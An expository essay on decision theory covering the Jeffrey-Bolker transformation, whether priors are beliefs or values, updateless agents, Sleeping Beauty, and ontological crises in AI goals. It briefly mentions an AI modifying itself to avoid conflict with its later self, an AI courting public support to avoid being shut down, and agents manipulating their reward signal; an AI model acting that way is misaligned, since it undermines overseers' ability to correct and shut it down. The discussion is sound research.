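Later work has narrowed the stipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially Savage's result in 2018 with only two constant acts, meaning acts that lead to the same outcome in every state. Someone must still find two outcomes whose value really is the same in every state. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, instead dropped the axiom about bets. This leaves expected utility with a state-dependent utility function, which a modeller can set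 up without first assigning probabilities to the states.

Some standard results in economics depend on having a unique probability function. In 1965 Kenneth Arrow found that every investor who dislikes risk will put some money into a risky asset if its expected return is higher than a safe asset's. An expected return is an average weighted by probabilities, so if an investor's choices fit several probability functions, the risky asset's expected return may be higher than the safe asset's under one of them and lower under another.

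### Probability times desirability

Jeffrey's theory has no basic outcomes, so it does not need the stipulation that their value is constant. But it has its own version of the problem, which is easiest to see with a quantity that combines the two things we want to separate. For each proposition $A$, let

$$Q(A) = P(A)\,V(A)$$

where $P$ is probability and $V$ is Jeffrey's desirability. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, who supplied the axioms for Jeffrey's theory, calls this quantity "value" in *The Logic of Decision* (1998), his notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour.

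Suppose $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true. The probability of "A or B" is then $P(A) + P(B)$, and Jeffrey's averaging rule gives its desirability:

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}$$

Multiplying both sides by the probability of "A or B" leaves

$$Q(A \text{ or } B) = Q(A) + Q(B)$$

So $Q$ adds up over exclusive propositions in the same way as probability does, and desirability is the ratio $Q/P$. Now take any four numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ and mix the two quantities:

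$$P' = cQ + dP \qquad\qquad Q' = aQ + bP$$

Both mixtures still add up over exclusive propositions, because each is a sum of things that do. Substituting $PV$ for $Q$ gives a new probability and a new desirability:

$$P' = P\,(cV + d) \qquad\qquad V' = \frac{Q'}{P'} = \frac{aV + b}{cV + d}$$

The new desirability automatically obeys Jeffrey's averaging rule with the new probabilities as weights. The new pair describes the same agent if the four numbers meet three conditions:

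- $cV(A) + d > 0$ for every proposition $A$ that the agent thinks possible, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.
- $cV(T) + d = 1$, where $T$ is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.
- $ad - bc > 0$, so that the ranking is not turned upside down.

The reason for the last condition appears when we subtract one new desirability from another:

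$$V'(A) - V'(B) = \frac{(ad - bc)\,\big(V(A) - V(B)\big)}{(cV(A) + d)(cV(B) + d)}$$

The denominator is positive, so if $ad - bc$ is positive too, $A$ is better than $B$ in the new description exactly when it was better in the old one. Changing $P$ and $V$ together in this way is called the Jeffrey-Bolker transformation. When $c = 0$, it changes only the zero and the unit of desirability, which every version of decision theory allows. When $c$ is not 0, the agent's beliefs change as well, unless it finds everything equally desirable.

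In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey calls these perspective transformations because the same formula describes how the spacing of points along a line appears to change when someone views them from a different place. In the 1960s Bolker proved that if two pairs of probabilities and desirabilities give the same preferences under his axioms, one of these transformations turns the first pair into the second. Broome (1990) explains the theorem accessibly in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*. In his own notes, Bolker calls this kind of uniqueness "weird" and contrasts it with the "classic" kind.

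Vladimir Nesov similarly pointed out in 2009 that $P$ and $Q$ play symmetrical roles and can be mixed. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, turned this into a picture, which his colleague Abram Demski later wrote up. Each proposition is an arrow that goes $P$ units across and $Q$ units up. Laying the arrows for two mutually exclusive propositions, A and B, end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". Steeper arrows represent more desirable propositions. The transformation rotates or stretches the whole picture without changing which arrows are steeper.

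### The traveller at the fork

In Demski's example, a traveller can take a left path or a right path and does not know which of two worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. She has not decided where to go, and she gives each of the four combinations of world and path a probability of 1/4.

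For example, the transformation with $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 1/2$ and $d = 1$ multiplies each probability by $1 + V/2$ and divides each desirability by the same factor.

| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World (city) | 1/4 | 1 | 3/8 | 0.67 |
| Right path, Left World (bandits) | 1/4 | −1 | 1/8 | −2 |
| Right path, Right World (village) | 1/4 | 0.5 | 5/16 | 0.4 |
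| Left path, Right World (swamp) | 1/4 | −0.5 | 3/16 | −0.67 |
| Left path | 1/2 | 0.25 | 9/16 | 0.22 |
| Right path | 1/2 | −0.25 | 7/16 | −0.29 |

Under both descriptions, she prefers the left path and ranks the four destinations in the same order. In the old description, the probability of each world doesn't depend on which path she takes. In the new one, her decision to go left is evidence that she is in Left World, which has a probability of 2/3 if she goes left and only 2/7 if she goes right.

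The new probabilities are those of an optimist, since every good case is more likely than before and every bad case less likely. The new desirabilities are those of a cautious person: the city is now not much better than the village, and the bandits are far worse than anything else. The optimism and the caution cancel out exactly. (A negative $c$ would make her a pessimist with a taste for long shots.)

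Here the two quantities have swapped places. The zero and unit of desirability are arbitrary, so we could equally write the old desirabilities as 1.5, 0.5, 1.25 and 0.75, which is $1 + V/2$ in each case. The new probability of each case is then its old probability multiplied by its old desirability. One modeller could take $P$ as the traveller's probabilities and another could take $Q$, and her preferences give no reason to choose one over the other as the record of what she believes.

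Schwarz's *A note on the scaling of desirability* describes how to factor out the influence of beliefs on desirability by looking only at propositions so specific that they leave nothing open. This works within a single description, but it does not help to choose between descriptions, because the transformation also changes the desirability of fully specific propositions. The four destinations are examples of such propositions if they settle everything the traveller cares about.

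This freedom is limited. Apart from the zero and unit of desirability, only the number $c$ can vary, and it must lie between −1 and 1 because the traveller's desirabilities run from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. Within that range, the city can be any number of times more or less likely than the bandits. The village and the swamp are closer in desirability than the city and the bandits, so the village can only be between a third and three times as likely as the swamp.

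If two propositions are equally desirable, the transformation multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes. Choices can reveal this ratio. Broome explains how to test whether two equally good, mutually exclusive prospects $A$ and $B$ are equally likely. The test uses a third prospect $C$ that is better or worse than both and excludes both. $A$ and $B$ are equally likely if the agent is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Choices can also reveal some differences in probability between prospects that are not equally good. If an agent prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$, but prefers "B or C" to "A or C", no description that fits these preferences can make $A$ and $B$ equally likely.

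This ambiguity can affect how a group combines its members' preferences. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that if a group's preferences obey expected utility theory and respect any preference that all its members share, the group's utility function can be the sum of theirs. Proofs in Savage's style show that this is possible only if all the members agree about probabilities. Broome found that in Jeffrey's theory it is enough that suitable transformations can make their probabilities agree. Two people who appear to disagree about the facts may therefore count as agreeing, and their preferences alone do not determine whether they disagree.

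### Agents that choose by what their acts cause

Many philosophers reject Jeffrey's theory as an account of how to choose, so the transformation may seem irrelevant to choices. Broome explains their objection with a prisoner's dilemma played against a twin. Both players get 5 if they both act nice and 1 if they both act nasty. If only one acts nasty, that player gets 7 and the other gets nothing. Because the twins think alike, one twin's acting nice is good news for that twin, as it means the other will probably act nice too. Jeffrey's theory therefore gives acting nice the higher desirability. But neither twin's act affects the other's, and each gets more by acting nasty, whatever the other does. Broome concludes that the theory may be wrong about decisions but is sound as a theory of how good it would be for a proposition to be true.

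Suppose the traveller chooses by what her acts cause. If she has the optimist's numbers, she will ignore the link between her path and the world, because going left does not cause Left World to exist. She still goes left with the numbers in the table, but with other numbers a causal chooser with the transformed beliefs and desires would take the other path. So if we know that an agent chooses causally and know what its acts can affect, its choices can sometimes rule out a transformed description.

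This does not leave us with a unique answer, because the two worlds are now states that do not depend on the act, and state-dependent utility applies to them. Let Left World have a probability of 2/3, whichever path she takes. Reduce the stakes there, so that the city is worth 0.75 and the bandits −0.75, and raise the stakes in Right World to the same level. The left path is still worth 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Someone who sees only her choices cannot tell whether she thinks Left World is more likely or cares more about what happens in it. (Wei Dai goes further and suggests that a probability may itself be a measure of caring.)

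### Ways to get a single answer

The transformation is unavailable if there is no limit to either how good or how bad things can be for the agent. The factor $cV + d$ must be positive everywhere. If $V$ has no upper limit, $c$ cannot be negative, and if $V$ has no lower limit, $c$ cannot be positive. So $c = 0$, and the probabilities are unique.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, thinks that rational agents should not have unbounded preferences, because of a version of the St. Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins a prize with a utility of 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible endings adds 1 to the game's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Ten years earlier, Broome had pointed out that Jeffrey's theory need not allow such a game, because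 it does not let people attach prizes to whatever probabilities they choose. But he found it unclear what unbounded preferences would look like. Jeffrey gave an exact condition for them, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque", so an observer would have trouble checking whether an agent meets it.

Savage's theory gets its unique answer by requiring the agent to have extra preferences, including preferences over acts that the agent thinks impossible. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares the two frameworks, gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it does not. Joyce similarly objects that using bets to compare the probabilities of any two events requires prizes that would make the agent equally well off whichever event occurred. Such prizes are hard to imagine if the events are reaching the golden city and meeting the bandits.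 Joyce concludes that other theories do no better than Jeffrey's at extracting beliefs from preferences that a person could have.

Richard Bradley stays closer to Jeffrey and adds conditionals, such as "if this is Left World, I will reach the city", to the things an agent can prefer. Preferences between conditionals can partly replace preferences between bets, because they let the agent consider a prize together with the event it depends on. In 1998 Bradley proved that suitable preferences of this kind determine a unique probability function. In his theory the probability of a conditional equals a conditional probability. Lewis proved in 1976 that this cannot hold for ordinary propositions, so Bradley's conditionals have to follow a different logic. The method also requires a rich set of preferences about conditionals, which most observed choices do not reveal.

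Joyce himself proposes to stop deriving beliefs from preferences. He gives the agent a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident the agent is in them, and puts separate requirements on it. For example, if the agent is more confident in $X$ than in $Y$, and $Z$ is incompatible with both, it must be more confident in "$X$ or $Z$" than in "$Y$ or $Z$". In 1964 the mathematician Villegas proved that a ranking that meets a few such requirements fits exactly one probability function. Once the probabilities are fixed, $c$ must be zero, and desirability is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

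Joyce argues that preferences alone cannot determine an agent's beliefs. Whenever an agent's preferences are bounded, there are propositions whose relative likelihood those preferences leave open. The agent could then be more confident in $X$ than in $Y$, and also more confident in not-$X$ than in not-$Y$, without any conflict with its preferences. If an agent had only the beliefs that its preferences imply, how much a person can believe would depend on how strongly she wants things. Joyce's counterexample is a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire and still thinks that some events are unlikely.

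This is a convincing argument that beliefs are more than a summary of preferences. But it also implies that choices are not enough to determine beliefs, since the confidence ranking is extra information that has to come from another source. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* points out that Savage's theorem already works in two steps, first deriving a ranking of confidence from preferences and then deriving probabilities from the ranking. Joyce uses only the second step and takes the ranking as given.

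The agent's own reports could supply the extra information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices. On that view, there is no reason to refuse other evidence about the agent's mind, including its own account. But it is hard to reward honest answers without bringing the problem back. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme under which forecasters do best, on average, by stating their real probabilities. It works only if the payment is worth the same in every state. The currency agent would report a probability of 1/2 for state 1 if the scheme paid in dollars, and 2/3 if it paid in yen.

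Another approach is to prefer the description that gives the agent the most accurate beliefs. If many travellers come to the fork and half of them turn out to be in Left World whichever path they take, the old description in the table fits the facts and the optimist's does not. This approach is sensible for a well-informed agent, but less useful for finding out whether an agent has false beliefs, because it assumes as far as possible that the agent has none.

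People in finance use two descriptions of the same choices every day. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely and the interest rate is zero. A contract that pays $100 only in a boom sells for $40, and one that pays $100 only in a slump sells for $60, because investors will be poorer in a slump and need the money more. To price a new contract, traders pretend that the slump has a probability of 0.6 and that investors care only about the average payment. If the contract pays $30 in a boom and $80 in a slump, its price is $0.4 \times 30 + 0.6 \times 80 = 60$ dollars. These adjusted probabilities are called the risk-neutral measure. Using them is harmless because traders know that 0.6 is not a forecast. A bank that wants to know how often to expect a slump needs the actual probability, 0.5, and it cannot work that out from the prices unless it knows how much more investors value money in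 a slump.

### What the choices leave open about the mechanism

The mathematics does not show that beliefs and goals are one thing. A commenter under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that probabilities and utilities can be derived from preferences, but preferences can also be derived from probabilities and utilities, so a derivation does not establish which is more basic. A sceptic in the discussion of Demski's example found the result unsurprising for a related reason. If a modeller starts with only a ranking and asks only to preserve it, nothing guarantees that one part of the formula will deserve the name "probability".

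Programs that make the same choices can work differently inside. We could write one program for the traveller that stores the old probabilities and desirabilities from the table and computes an average for each path, and another that stores the optimist's numbers. If both ranked the paths by Jeffrey's formula, they would make the same choices, whatever evidence they received about the world, but anyone who read their memory would find different beliefs. A simpler program might store only a score for each path, 0.25 for left and −0.25 for right, with no separate record of how likely or desirable anything was. For that program, there may be no fact about which of the two descriptions is correct.

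Demski concludes from the transformation that an agent can estimate how good various events would be without having a utility function. He finds this closer to how people think, since it is fairly easy to compare two events and almost impossible to compare two complete descriptions of the world. That is a reasonable guess about people, but the mathematics is equally consistent with an agent that has a utility function and a separate store of beliefs.

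The two programs with separate stores can behave differently once someone changes their goals. Suppose an engineer replaces the desirabilities in both with the goal of being in Left World, whichever path they take to get there. The program with the old probabilities is indifferent between the paths, because it gives Left World a probability of 1/2 on either one. The optimist goes left, because it gives Left World a probability of 2/3 on that path and 2/7 on the other. The engineer could not have predicted this difference from any choice the programs made between the original options. To predict what a system will do with a new goal, the engineer has to know whether it stores beliefs and, if so, which ones.

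## The view that probabilities are part of what an agent cares about

Suppose the engineer looks inside the system and finds a list of possible worlds with a number beside each. To choose an act, the system multiplies each number by how good the outcome would be in that world and adds up the results. If one world's number is twice another's, the system may believe that world is twice as likely to be real, or it may care about that world twice as much. The calculation is the same in both cases. Wei Dai has suggested that an agent's prior, its starting probabilities, may be better understood as how much the agent cares about each world.

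### Four readings of a prior

In December 2009, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai asked what the weights in a prior mean. Each weight belongs to a possible world, meaning a complete history of a universe. He considered four readings:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
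- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

He thinks the main problem with all four is that the weights are arbitrary. An agent that has observed nothing should have a prior that expresses total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. One popular prior treats each world as the output of a computer program and gives shorter programs more weight. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, and an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to prefer one language. Appealing to evolution doesn't solve the problem, because if evolution gave people a sensible prior by something like learning from evidence, it needed a prior too.

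Wei Dai leans towards treating probabilities as part of what an agent cares about, because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He admits that this may only add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values", where it may stay unsolved.

A commenter objected that if he can choose the weights, he might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where he gets what he wants. Wei Dai replied that people don't have this prior. Someone who also cares about the less convenient worlds has a reason to act well in them, and has no more reason to change their weights than to assign every outcome infinite utility. He suggested imagining a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. He argued that anyone who would still not spend all their money on lottery tickets after hearing it already cares more about simple worlds. The commenter thought this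 was a good point, but added that he had tried wishing for things when he was younger and it had failed, which seemed to him to be evidence about the world he was actually in.

The lottery test shows that the caring reading is consistent with how people behave. It does not favour that reading over the ordinary one, because a person who *believes* he lives in a simple world would not put all his money into lottery tickets either.

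### An agent that keeps its prior

A stronger reason for the caring reading comes from the updateless agent, which Wei Dai described in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best under its prior, whatever it has since observed. Wei Dai's version has a list of programs, each representing a possible world, and preferences about how they run. When it observes something, it works out which programs depend on its response, then picks the response with the best total result, using the weights it gave the programs at the start.

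An agent that never updates its weights usually makes the same choices as one that learns in the ordinary way. Wei Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes out. The ten balls can come out in 3,628,800 orders, and we can treat each order as a world with equal weight. If the first ball is red, the agent's next answer affects only the 1,814,400 worlds that begin with a red ball, so it can ignore the others without changing any weights. The second ball is also red in 806,400 of those worlds, so the best answer is 4/9, the same answer an agent that updated its probabilities would give.

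In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov had published a case where the agent can't ignore the other worlds. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, an imaginary being called Omega, which never lies and can predict what people will do, has tossed a fair coin. It tells you that the coin landed tails and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

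$$0.5 \times (-100) + 0.5 \times 10{,}000 = 4{,}950$$

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying just costs $100. The wiki entry *updateless decision theory* points out that the two most common kinds of agent, which judge acts by what they cause or by what they are evidence for, both refuse at this point, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. The entry considers this a safety problem, because an AI that foresees such a conflict with its later self has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky.

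The updateless agent pays, because what Omega does in the heads world depends on how the agent responds to tails. But the agent has seen the coin land tails. If a stranger offered it an ordinary bet on the coin, it would bet on tails at any odds, since nothing in the heads world depends on that bet. So the weight of 1/2 that it still gives to heads is not its current belief about the coin. On Wei Dai's reading, it is how much the agent cares about what happens if the coin lands heads.

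The payment has other possible explanations. One commenter argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does something in a given situation, you have to do it when the situation arises. On that account, the 1/2 is a belief the agent held before the toss, and the agent pays because it sticks to the plan it would have made then.

An unusual belief could also explain the payment. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent that can't tell it is a copy. An agent that hears the request may then be the copy, and if it is, agreeing to pay will bring about the $10,000. Even an agent that cares only about what its acts cause will pay if it assigns a probability above 1/101 to being the copy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) studies this approach in general, and requires that the rule for forming such beliefs not depend on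 the agent's utility function. So the case shows that the weights guiding a choice can differ from what the agent currently knows, but it doesn't show that those weights must be values.

An updateless agent's prior also continues to affect its decisions after it has seen the evidence. Another commenter imagined No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have *refused* Omega. An agent that updates can ignore No-mega once it has met Omega, but an updateless agent must still include No-mega when it calculates expected value. If the prior probability of meeting No-mega rather than Omega is $p$, the agent should pay Omega only if $4{,}950(1-p) > 10{,}000p$, which requires $p$ to be below about 0.33.

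In the most general version of Wei Dai's theory, an agent may not have a weight for each world. Its preferences can be about combinations of what happens in different worlds, and these reduce to probabilities and utilities only if they satisfy independence. In his example, one box contains an apple and another an orange, and both are free. A third box costs a penny and contains an apple or an orange, depending on a coin toss. An agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to buy the third box, because it is worth the average of the other two minus a penny. But an updateless agent may buy it because it wants an apple in one world and an orange in the other. Wei Dai says such an agent has no belief about which world is real.

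### Sleeping Beauty's ticket

The same overlap between probabilities and values appears in puzzles about an agent's own place in the world. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put a woman to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell one waking from another. Philosophers disagree about what probability she should assign to tails when she wakes.

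"Halfers" say the probability of tails is 1/2, because she always knew she would wake up and so has learned nothing. "Thirders" say it is 2/3 (and so 1/3 for heads). If the researchers repeated the experiment a hundred times, the coin would land tails in about half of them, but about two thirds of the wakings (100 of 150) would follow tails.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, leaves this argument aside and works out what Beauty should do. At each waking she can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He lets her choose a policy on Sunday, when everyone agrees that the probability of tails is 1/2, and assumes that she can commit her later selves to it. Suppose the price is $x$ pounds and she wants the largest total gain. On tails she will buy two tickets, so the policy of buying is worth

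$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2(1-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-x) = 1 - \tfrac{3}{2}x$$

She should buy at any price below 2/3, as a thirder would. But suppose she treats her two wakings as separate people and cares about their average gain. Two gains of $1-x$ have an average of $1-x$, so the policy is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-x) = \tfrac{1}{2} - x$$

Now she should buy only at a price below 1/2, as a halfer would. Each side of the coin has a probability of 1/2 in both calculations, and only her values have changed.

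Her limit can also fall between the two. If she averages over $n$ other people as well as her own wakings, she should buy below

$$\frac{2(1+n)}{4+3n}$$

This is 0.57 with one other person and 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as the number grows.

To infer Beauty's beliefs from the price she pays, an observer must also know how she makes decisions. Her two wakings are identical, so if she buys at one she buys at the other. When she decides, she may count both purchases or only the one she is causing now. If she wants the largest total gain, the highest price she will pay is as follows.

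| | Counts only this purchase | Counts both purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks tails has probability 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Thinks tails has probability 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A limit of 2/3 therefore fits both a halfer and a thirder.

Thirders sometimes argue that they win more from betting. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that when payoffs add up across wakings, a thirder who considers only what her acts cause always maximises her overall expected payout, but a halfer sometimes does not. Armstrong objects that betting arguments for thirding assume something about how much Beauty's different selves value one another. Overall payout is the right measure only if she wants to add up the gains from every waking.

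With some prizes it is less obvious that she should. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty chooses between a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and a piece of chocolate with probability $p$. The value of $p$ that makes her indifferent is supposed to be her probability of heads. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is twice as good as eating it once, this value is 1/3. If it is no better than eating it once, all that matters is whether she gets any chocolate, and $p$ has to satisfy

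$$\tfrac{1}{2}p + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-(1-p)^2\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This gives about 0.38, which is neither the halfer's answer nor the thirder's. Her "probability" now depends on a philosophical opinion about repeated experiences.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends his approach to agents that are not identical. These agents treat their decisions as linked whenever believing in the link would make it true, and then maximise expected utility with ordinary probabilities, including 1/2 for the coin. The theory therefore supports a narrower claim than Wei Dai's, because it replaces beliefs about which waking this is with values but keeps the prior over worlds.

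Even the narrower claim is controversial. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that the rules for forming beliefs about one's own place in the world have their own justification and need not follow from a decision theory. If so, there may be a fact about what Beauty should believe, even though her bets can't reveal it. Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) says that treating these rules as preferences "seems to sidestep the problem", and asks where such preferences are supposed to come from.

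### Which parts of a person an AI should correct

These puzzles matter for Coherent Extrapolated Volition, a proposal in which a very powerful AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on that. The AI would correct people's beliefs but not their values, so the outcome depends on what counts as a belief, as Wei Dai points out in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*.

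Suppose Beauty wants to buy the ticket for 60p, and the AI is convinced that tails has a probability of 1/2. If she wants it because she thinks the probability is 2/3, the AI will correct her and she will then refuse it. But if she wants it because she adds up the gains from both wakings, the AI will respect that and she will buy it.

A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* objected that if probability weights measure how much a person cares about each possible world, a creationist and a rational atheist differ only in taste. Wei Dai replied that a person's decisions can still be right or wrong given their weights, but that choosing the initial weights is a job for moral philosophy, like choosing a utility function. An AI that treats the creationist's prior as a belief would replace it with its own, while one that treats it as a value would keep it and act partly for the sake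 of worlds it would otherwise almost ignore.

One commenter on the dichotomy post said it doesn't matter how we divide preferences into two parts, because the behaviour is the same either way. Wei Dai replied that it does matter for Coherent Extrapolated Volition, and that if it *shouldn't*, this looks like an argument against that proposal. Someone else accepted that conclusion and argued that the AI would need enough public support to avoid being shut down, so it would have to appeal to people with their biases intact.

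Wei Dai's answer seems right. Any procedure that changes either a person's beliefs or their values while keeping the other has to tell the two apart, and it can't do that from the person's choices alone. The AI could examine people's brains instead, but that would work only if brains store beliefs and values separately.

### A line in a different place

One reply to Wei Dai is that an updateless agent still has something like beliefs and values. Its knowledge changes as it observes more, while its prior and utility function stay fixed. On this view, its knowledge plays the role of belief, and its prior is part of its values, along with its utility function. Wei Dai accepted this, but said that people distinguish beliefs from values in a different way, closer to the distinction between probability and utility. His updateless agent also has beliefs about mathematics, which it needs to work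 out the consequences of its choices.

This suggests another rule for extrapolating what people want, which is to give them the evidence they lack without changing their priors or utilities. An AI following this rule would not have to decide whether a prior is really a belief. But the rule would also preserve some priors that look plainly mistaken. Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. A preference for simple worlds does not prove the friend wrong, because "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" can be written as a very short program in some programming language.

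For most everyday questions, evidence makes the prior much less important. Suppose one person starts with even odds on a claim and another with odds of 1 to 1,000. They then see twenty independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The evidence multiplies both people's odds by about a million, so the first is almost certain and the second gives the claim a probability of 99.9%. Whether we call their starting points beliefs or values, an AI that saw the same evidence would get nearly the same result.

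But this works only if both people learn from evidence in the usual way and have enough of it. Matolcsi says that priors converge with unlimited evidence, which nobody has. He still uses probabilities for things like rain or hyperinflation, but he refuses to give one for being in a simulation and wants to know what decision depends on the answer. Whether an AI treats a person's prior as a belief or a value matters most for questions like the simulation one.

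A commenter on Wei Dai's 2023 post proposed that an aligned AI should learn its user's prior, much as it would learn the user's values. The commenter added that this is not enough, because the AI needs a prior of its own to start learning.

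## The view that goals depend on the agent's concepts

An agent assigns prior weights and utilities to possible worlds, which it can describe only with the concepts it has. This is true whether the weights are beliefs or values. For example, an agent with no concept of rain can neither expect rain nor mind it. In March 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected on these grounds to separating beliefs from goals. An agent's goals use the same concepts as its beliefs, so learning that replaces those concepts changes both.

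An agent's ontology is the set of concepts it uses to describe the world. Most learning leaves the ontology unchanged. A new forecast, for example, changes only the walker's probability of rain. Ngo's objection is about learning that changes the ontology itself, and so changes what the agent's probabilities refer to.

### When a concept splits

Suppose engineers build a medical robot that distinguishes only two outcomes for a patient. It gives X, "alive", a utility of 1, and Y, "dead", a utility of 0. The robot then studies medicine and replaces these concepts with three. In $x_1$ the patient recovers and wakes up, and in $y$ he is dead. In $x_2$ his heart keeps beating, as in X, but he will never be conscious again, as in Y.

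The robot can put a patient on a ventilator, which always leads to $x_2$, or it can operate, which leads to $x_1$ with probability 0.6 and to $y$ otherwise. If $x_1$ keeps the utility of X and $y$ keeps the utility of Y, operating has an expected utility of 0.6. The value of the ventilator depends on how the robot translates $x_2$.

| How the robot translates $x_2$ | Ventilator | Operation | Choice |
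|---|---|---|---|
| As alive, because the heart beats | 1 | 0.6 | ventilator |
| As dead, because he will never wake | 0 | 0.6 | operation |
| As halfway between | 0.5 | 0.6 | operation |

The old utilities don't include a number for $x_2$, and new evidence doesn't provide one. The robot might learn that the operation works more often than it thought, or that some of these patients do wake up. Either discovery could change its decision, but neither would show how much a permanent coma is worth.

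The robot could treat the right translation as one more unknown and give each of the two extreme answers a probability of 1/2, which leads to the operation. But it is hard to see what observation could change these probabilities, so they would not really be beliefs.

Those who think beliefs and goals can be separated can reply that "alive" was always shorthand for something more precise. This is sometimes true of people. Someone who thinks about comas for the first time may find that she cared all along about waking up. But if the robot's goal is just a number stored next to a symbol, the robot has no underlying, more precise goal to discover.

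Once the robot in the example has chosen a translation, it again has a probability and a utility for every outcome. An agent can therefore still have separate beliefs and goals at any given moment, but its beliefs cannot always change while its goals stay the same.

### Translating a goal automatically

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a general procedure for making this choice. An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a better model of the world in which its original goal may not be well defined. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands as the motion of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are not clearly defined objects, so the agent's new ontology may contain nothing that its goal refers to.

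Engineers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which don't depend on its theory of the world. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, works this way. De Blanc finds this unsatisfying because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may try to manipulate the signal.

He proposes translating the old utility function into the new ontology. Let $\phi$ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities under that distribution. The hard part is finding $\phi$ from the structure of the two models alone, without relying on the names of the states.

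De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. He also uses a second map, $\psi$, from the old model to the new one. If the maps are good, either model can simulate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, we can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there, and translate the result back. Let $T^a$ be the table of transition probabilities for action $a$, let $A$ be the table of observation probabilities, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for old and new. The maps should satisfy

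$$\psi\,T_0^a\,\phi \approx T_1^a \qquad\qquad A_0\,\phi \approx A_1$$

and the same again with the models swapped. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. A computer then searches for the maps with the smallest total mismatch.

He tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places to stand. The agent wants to be at the right end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The best of ten searches matched each end with the corresponding end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places (0.503 and 0.496). The right end therefore has a utility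 of 1 and every other place has 0, as most people would expect.

But this goal was easy to translate, because the agent can see when it has reached the right end. Suppose it had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same map would give that place a utility of 1 and the new middle place a utility of 0.503. The agent would then choose a 60% chance of the second place over the certainty of the middle place. The 0.503 comes from the shape of the corridor, not from how much the agent would like the middle.

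For the medical robot, the answer would depend on its sensors. If it has only a pulse monitor, a patient in a coma gives the same reading as any other living patient, so a good map will classify him as alive. If it can also tell whether patients respond, and in its old model patients with a pulse always do, the old model gives zero probability to what the robot sees when it examines a patient in a coma. The mismatch is then infinite however the robot translates $x_2$, so the method gives no answer.

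De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. His searches ended in several local optima, so an agent that searched badly could end up with a different goal.

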